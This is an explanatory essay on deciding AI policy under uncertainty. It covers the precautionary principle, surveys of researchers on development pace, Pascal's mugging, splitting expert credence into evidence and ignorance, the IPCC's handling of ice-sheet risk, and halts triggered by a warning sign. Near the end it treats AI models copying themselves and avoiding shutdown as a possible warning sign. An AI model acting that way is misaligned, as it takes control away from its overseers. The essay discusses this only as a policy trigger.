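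The precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a serious danger without waiting for proof, supports contradictory policies on AI. Under this principle, a government should restrict AI because a minority of experts expect catastrophe without restrictions, but it should also not restrict AI because another minority expect restrictions to make catastrophe more likely. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this objection in general terms in *Laws of Fear* (2005), arguing that the principle, taken literally, rules out every option, including doing nothing.

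A common argument for delay is that a government can lift a restriction but nobody can reverse extinction. This is a good reason to prefer delay when everything else is equal, but some restrictions could also have permanent effects. For example, a worldwide halt might require governments to monitor large computers everywhere, and a government with that power might not give it up. Testing requirements are much easier to repeal, so governments can justify them with less certainty.

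Some people already weigh the two dangers explicitly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports a survey of 111 US national-security experts. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, supported the survey. According to the press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), 61% thought an AI catastrophe was already likely enough to make them question the pursuit of American leadership in AI. Only 40% thought there was at least a 5% chance that AI would kill 10 million or more people by 2050. If the same people answered both questions and had the same kind of event in mind, at least a fifth of them considered a probability below 5% high enough to question that pursuit.

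### What pace of development do AI researchers want?

AI researchers do not agree on a policy. In the December 2024 survey, AI Impacts asked which global pace of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. According to Portfolio, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. The same respondents gave a median probability of 10% for an existential catastrophe.

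Different levels of worry cannot fully explain why researchers disagree about slowing down. About 51% of respondents gave catastrophe at least a 10% chance, but only 34% wanted a slower pace. If similar people answered both questions, at least a sixth of researchers gave catastrophe at least a 10% chance and still did not want to slow down. Fear of falling behind a rival should not have influenced them, because they were told to assume that any change of speed would affect all projects equally. They may have expected great benefits from AI, or doubted that a slower pace would make it safer.

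Researchers agreed more on less demanding measures, and 72% wanted more safety research. Support for a "much slower" pace rose from 5% in 2023 to 9% in 2024. The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers* reports that 15.6% wanted a much faster pace in the 2023 round, about three times the share that wanted a much slower one. The wording of the question also makes a difference. In another survey of researchers, reported by Tech Brew (2025), four in ten disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible and 29% agreed.

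The Cybernews poll of October 2026 suggests that more researchers may now want to slow down. Playtech reports that 39.2% of respondents wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, 15.7% wanted to pause it and 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace. But only 103 people took part, 44% of them from Europe and 21% from North America. Even if they had been a random sample of AI researchers, 55% of whom wanted to slow or pause, the share of the whole field could be anywhere from about 45% to 65%. People who felt strongly after a summer of alarming news may also have been more willing to answer. The question was what developers should do, not which pace would make respondents most optimistic, so the difference from 34% does not measure a change of opinion.

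*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a new survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping. This is probably the same poll, so it should not count as a second piece of evidence.

### Do tiny probabilities of vast losses justify anything?

Multiplying probabilities by losses leads to strange conclusions when the losses have no limit. In "Pascal's Mugging" (2009), Nick Bostrom imagines an unarmed stranger who asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. However improbable Pascal finds the promise, the stranger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

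Arguments about extinction can take the same form. If humanity's future could contain 10³⁰ people, then lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁰ would save ten billion lives on average, more than the number of people now alive. By this reasoning, almost any scheme that might conceivably lower that risk would matter more than ending hunger.

One response is to ignore probabilities below some limit, such as one in a million. But the result depends on how people group the risks. If each of 10,000 factories has a 1 in 2 million chance of causing a disaster, every owner can ignore the danger, although together the factories have about a 0.5% chance of causing at least one. Another response is to put an upper limit on how bad any loss can be. This keeps tiny chances of enormous losses from dominating the decision, but it means that beyond a certain point further deaths hardly count.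 It also helps to look for equally tiny probabilities of the opposite outcome. If there is no evidence about what a scheme would do, it may be as likely to cause extinction as to prevent it, and the two possibilities cancel out.

The AI dispute is mostly about much larger probabilities. A credence of 0.1% is thousands of times the chance of dying on an ordinary car journey, and people wear seat belts on those journeys. The calculations for testing and the halt also included only living people, so they did not depend on a vast future population. The objection does apply to someone who gives an AI catastrophe a one in a trillion chance but wants to spend heavily to prevent it for the sake of 10³⁰ descendants.

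### How strong is the evidence on each side?

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argues that a single probability mixes what experts have evidence for with what they don't know. He imagines someone who has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so her Belief in rolling a star, in the technical sense of the evidence for it, is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so its Plausibility, or what remains after subtracting the evidence against it, is 4/6. If she had to give a single probability, she might say 1/3, because one of the three sides she has seen has a star.

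Lohn suggests dividing an expert's confidence about AI catastrophe into three parts that add up to 1: evidence for catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance. He calculates the probability of catastrophe by dividing the first part by the sum of the first two. If two experts both say 25%, one might assign 0.25 for, 0.75 against and nothing to ignorance, because she thinks she understands the problem and that catastrophe is fairly unlikely. The other might assign 0.001 for, 0.003 against and 0.996 to ignorance, because she thinks almost nothing is known.

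Experts can therefore agree on how strong the evidence for catastrophe is and still disagree about its probability. Lohn illustrates this with invented figures for the two groups in the adversarial collaboration, whose estimates started at about 0.1% and 25%. Both groups could rate the strength of the evidence for catastrophe at 0.0005. If the sceptics rated the evidence against it at 0.4995 and the concerned group at 0.0015, their probabilities would differ by a factor of 250. They would disagree only about the evidence for safety, so they could stop arguing about the evidence for catastrophe. To find out whether this is so, Lohn recommends also asking every expert how strong the evidence is for catastrophe and how strong it is against.

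The questions are more useful than the arithmetic. A person could just as well split her ignorance equally between the two outcomes, which would make the second expert's probability 50% instead of 25%. Lohn also shows that the rules for combining experts' views give very different results. Two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe can have a combined Belief anywhere from 3% to 32%, depending on the rule and on whether they assign the remainder to ignorance or to safety. He accepts that this is an important shortcoming and that experts' answers would still be attempts to measure the unknowable.

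High Plausibility is not enough to justify a drastic measure either. Someone who knows nothing about a new food additive has to treat it as fully plausible both that the additive causes cancer and that it prevents cancer. A government that acted on Plausibility alone would therefore face the same contradiction as one that applied precaution to both sides. But knowing that ignorance explains most of a disagreement helps a government choose between measures, because testing and research are more valuable when experts don't already understand the problem.

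### The climate panel and the ice sheets

The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) faced a similar problem in its 2021 report. It could estimate the effects of most causes of sea-level rise fairly well, but scientists disagreed about whether parts of the Antarctic ice sheet might collapse quickly. Averaging the two kinds of estimate would have hidden that disagreement, and leaving out the possible collapse would have left readers unaware of the danger.

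The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reported its likely range for sea-level rise separately from higher figures in which it had low confidence. For very high greenhouse-gas emissions, the likely range was 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100, where "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. The panel added that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 and 5 metres by 2150 "cannot be ruled out due to deep uncertainty in ice sheet processes" (quoted in RealClimate, 2021). It did not give these higher figures a probability.

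A planner can use the two kinds of information for different decisions. Someone building a seaside car park can rely on the likely range, because a flooded car park is cheap to replace. Someone choosing a site for a nuclear power station should also consider the 2 metres. The *Frequently Asked Questions* on the US government's sea-level website recommend preparing for a wide range of outcomes with adaptable strategies. British planners did this for the Thames in 2012. They decided to monitor the sea and other conditions and bring forward larger defences if the water rises faster than expected, rather than build for the worst case at once.

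A report on AI could also separate what most experts expect from what they cannot rule out, but it would have much less to put in the first category than a sea-level report does. Sea-level scientists have over a century of measurements and a well-tested theory of how water expands as it warms, so only part of their forecast is deeply uncertain. Sea level also rises slowly enough for people to build a barrier after the first signs of trouble, while people might not have that much time to respond to problems with AI.

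### Policies for several credences at once

A government that cannot choose between credences of 0.1%, 2% and 17% can compare its options at all three. In the earlier example, testing gives a small net benefit at each, while the halt loses $49,000 per person at 0.1% and gains $120,000 at 17%. Two well-known rules for such cases give opposite advice. One is to choose the option with the best worst-case result, which favours testing. The other is to minimise the largest possible regret, meaning how much worse the chosen option turns out than the best one available. This favours the halt, because testing alone would forgo about $118,000 per person if 17% is right, while the halt would forgo about $49,000 if 0.1% is right.

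Looking for another option is often better. Suppose that, for $100 per person, the government could prepare a halt and impose it only after a specified warning sign. Suppose also that the sign would appear in time in 80% of cases where catastrophe was coming, and in 1% of cases where it wasn't. The table shows the net benefit per person.

| Policy | Credence 0.1% | Credence 2% | Credence 17% |
|---|---|---|---|
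| Testing | +$5 | +$195 | +$1,695 |
| Halt now | −$49,000 | −$30,000 | +$120,000 |
| Halt only after the warning sign | +$160 | +$14,600 | +$128,700 |

Waiting for the sign is the best of the three policies whatever probability experts assign, because the government would seldom impose an unnecessary halt. Experts who will never agree on the probability could all support this policy.

However, they would have to agree on how reliable the sign is. If it gave a false alarm in 5% of safe cases instead of 1%, the policy would lose about $1,800 per person by the estimate of someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1%. If the sign appeared in time in only 30% of real catastrophes, someone who puts that probability at 17% would do much better to halt now. Yudkowsky and Soares expect no second chance after a dangerous system appears, so they have good reason to reject a policy of waiting.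 The disagreement has moved from the probability of catastrophe to the probability of a timely warning, which researchers can at least study by checking whether tests catch AI systems that misbehave.

Finding a sign that both sides accept is also hard. The best shared crux in the adversarial collaboration was whether AI models can copy themselves and avoid being shut down. Even a finding that they can would raise the median sceptic's credence only to 1%, below the 5% needed to justify the halt in the example. Under both sides' views, that finding could justify stricter testing, but a halt would require a stronger sign or several signs together.

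People in the industry have started to ask for this kind of preparation. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories of the July 2026 letter wanted the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. A person could sign the letter at almost any credence discussed here, though some newspapers described it as a call to slow down immediately. Anthropic has also called for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing development, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

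The option to stop development is of little use unless someone will exercise it. When the warning sign appears, the company that has to stop will have a valuable product almost ready and a strong incentive to argue that the sign means something else. Agreeing in advance on what counts as the sign makes that harder, especially if an outside body decides whether it has appeared. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* suggests that researchers make a conditional pledge to slow their work on more capable systems. Signing such a pledge would be a stronger statement than signing an open letter, because the signatories would be promising to make a personal sacrifice. But if the only condition were that enough colleagues had signed, the pledge would take effect when researchers became worried, whether or not the systems had become more dangerous.
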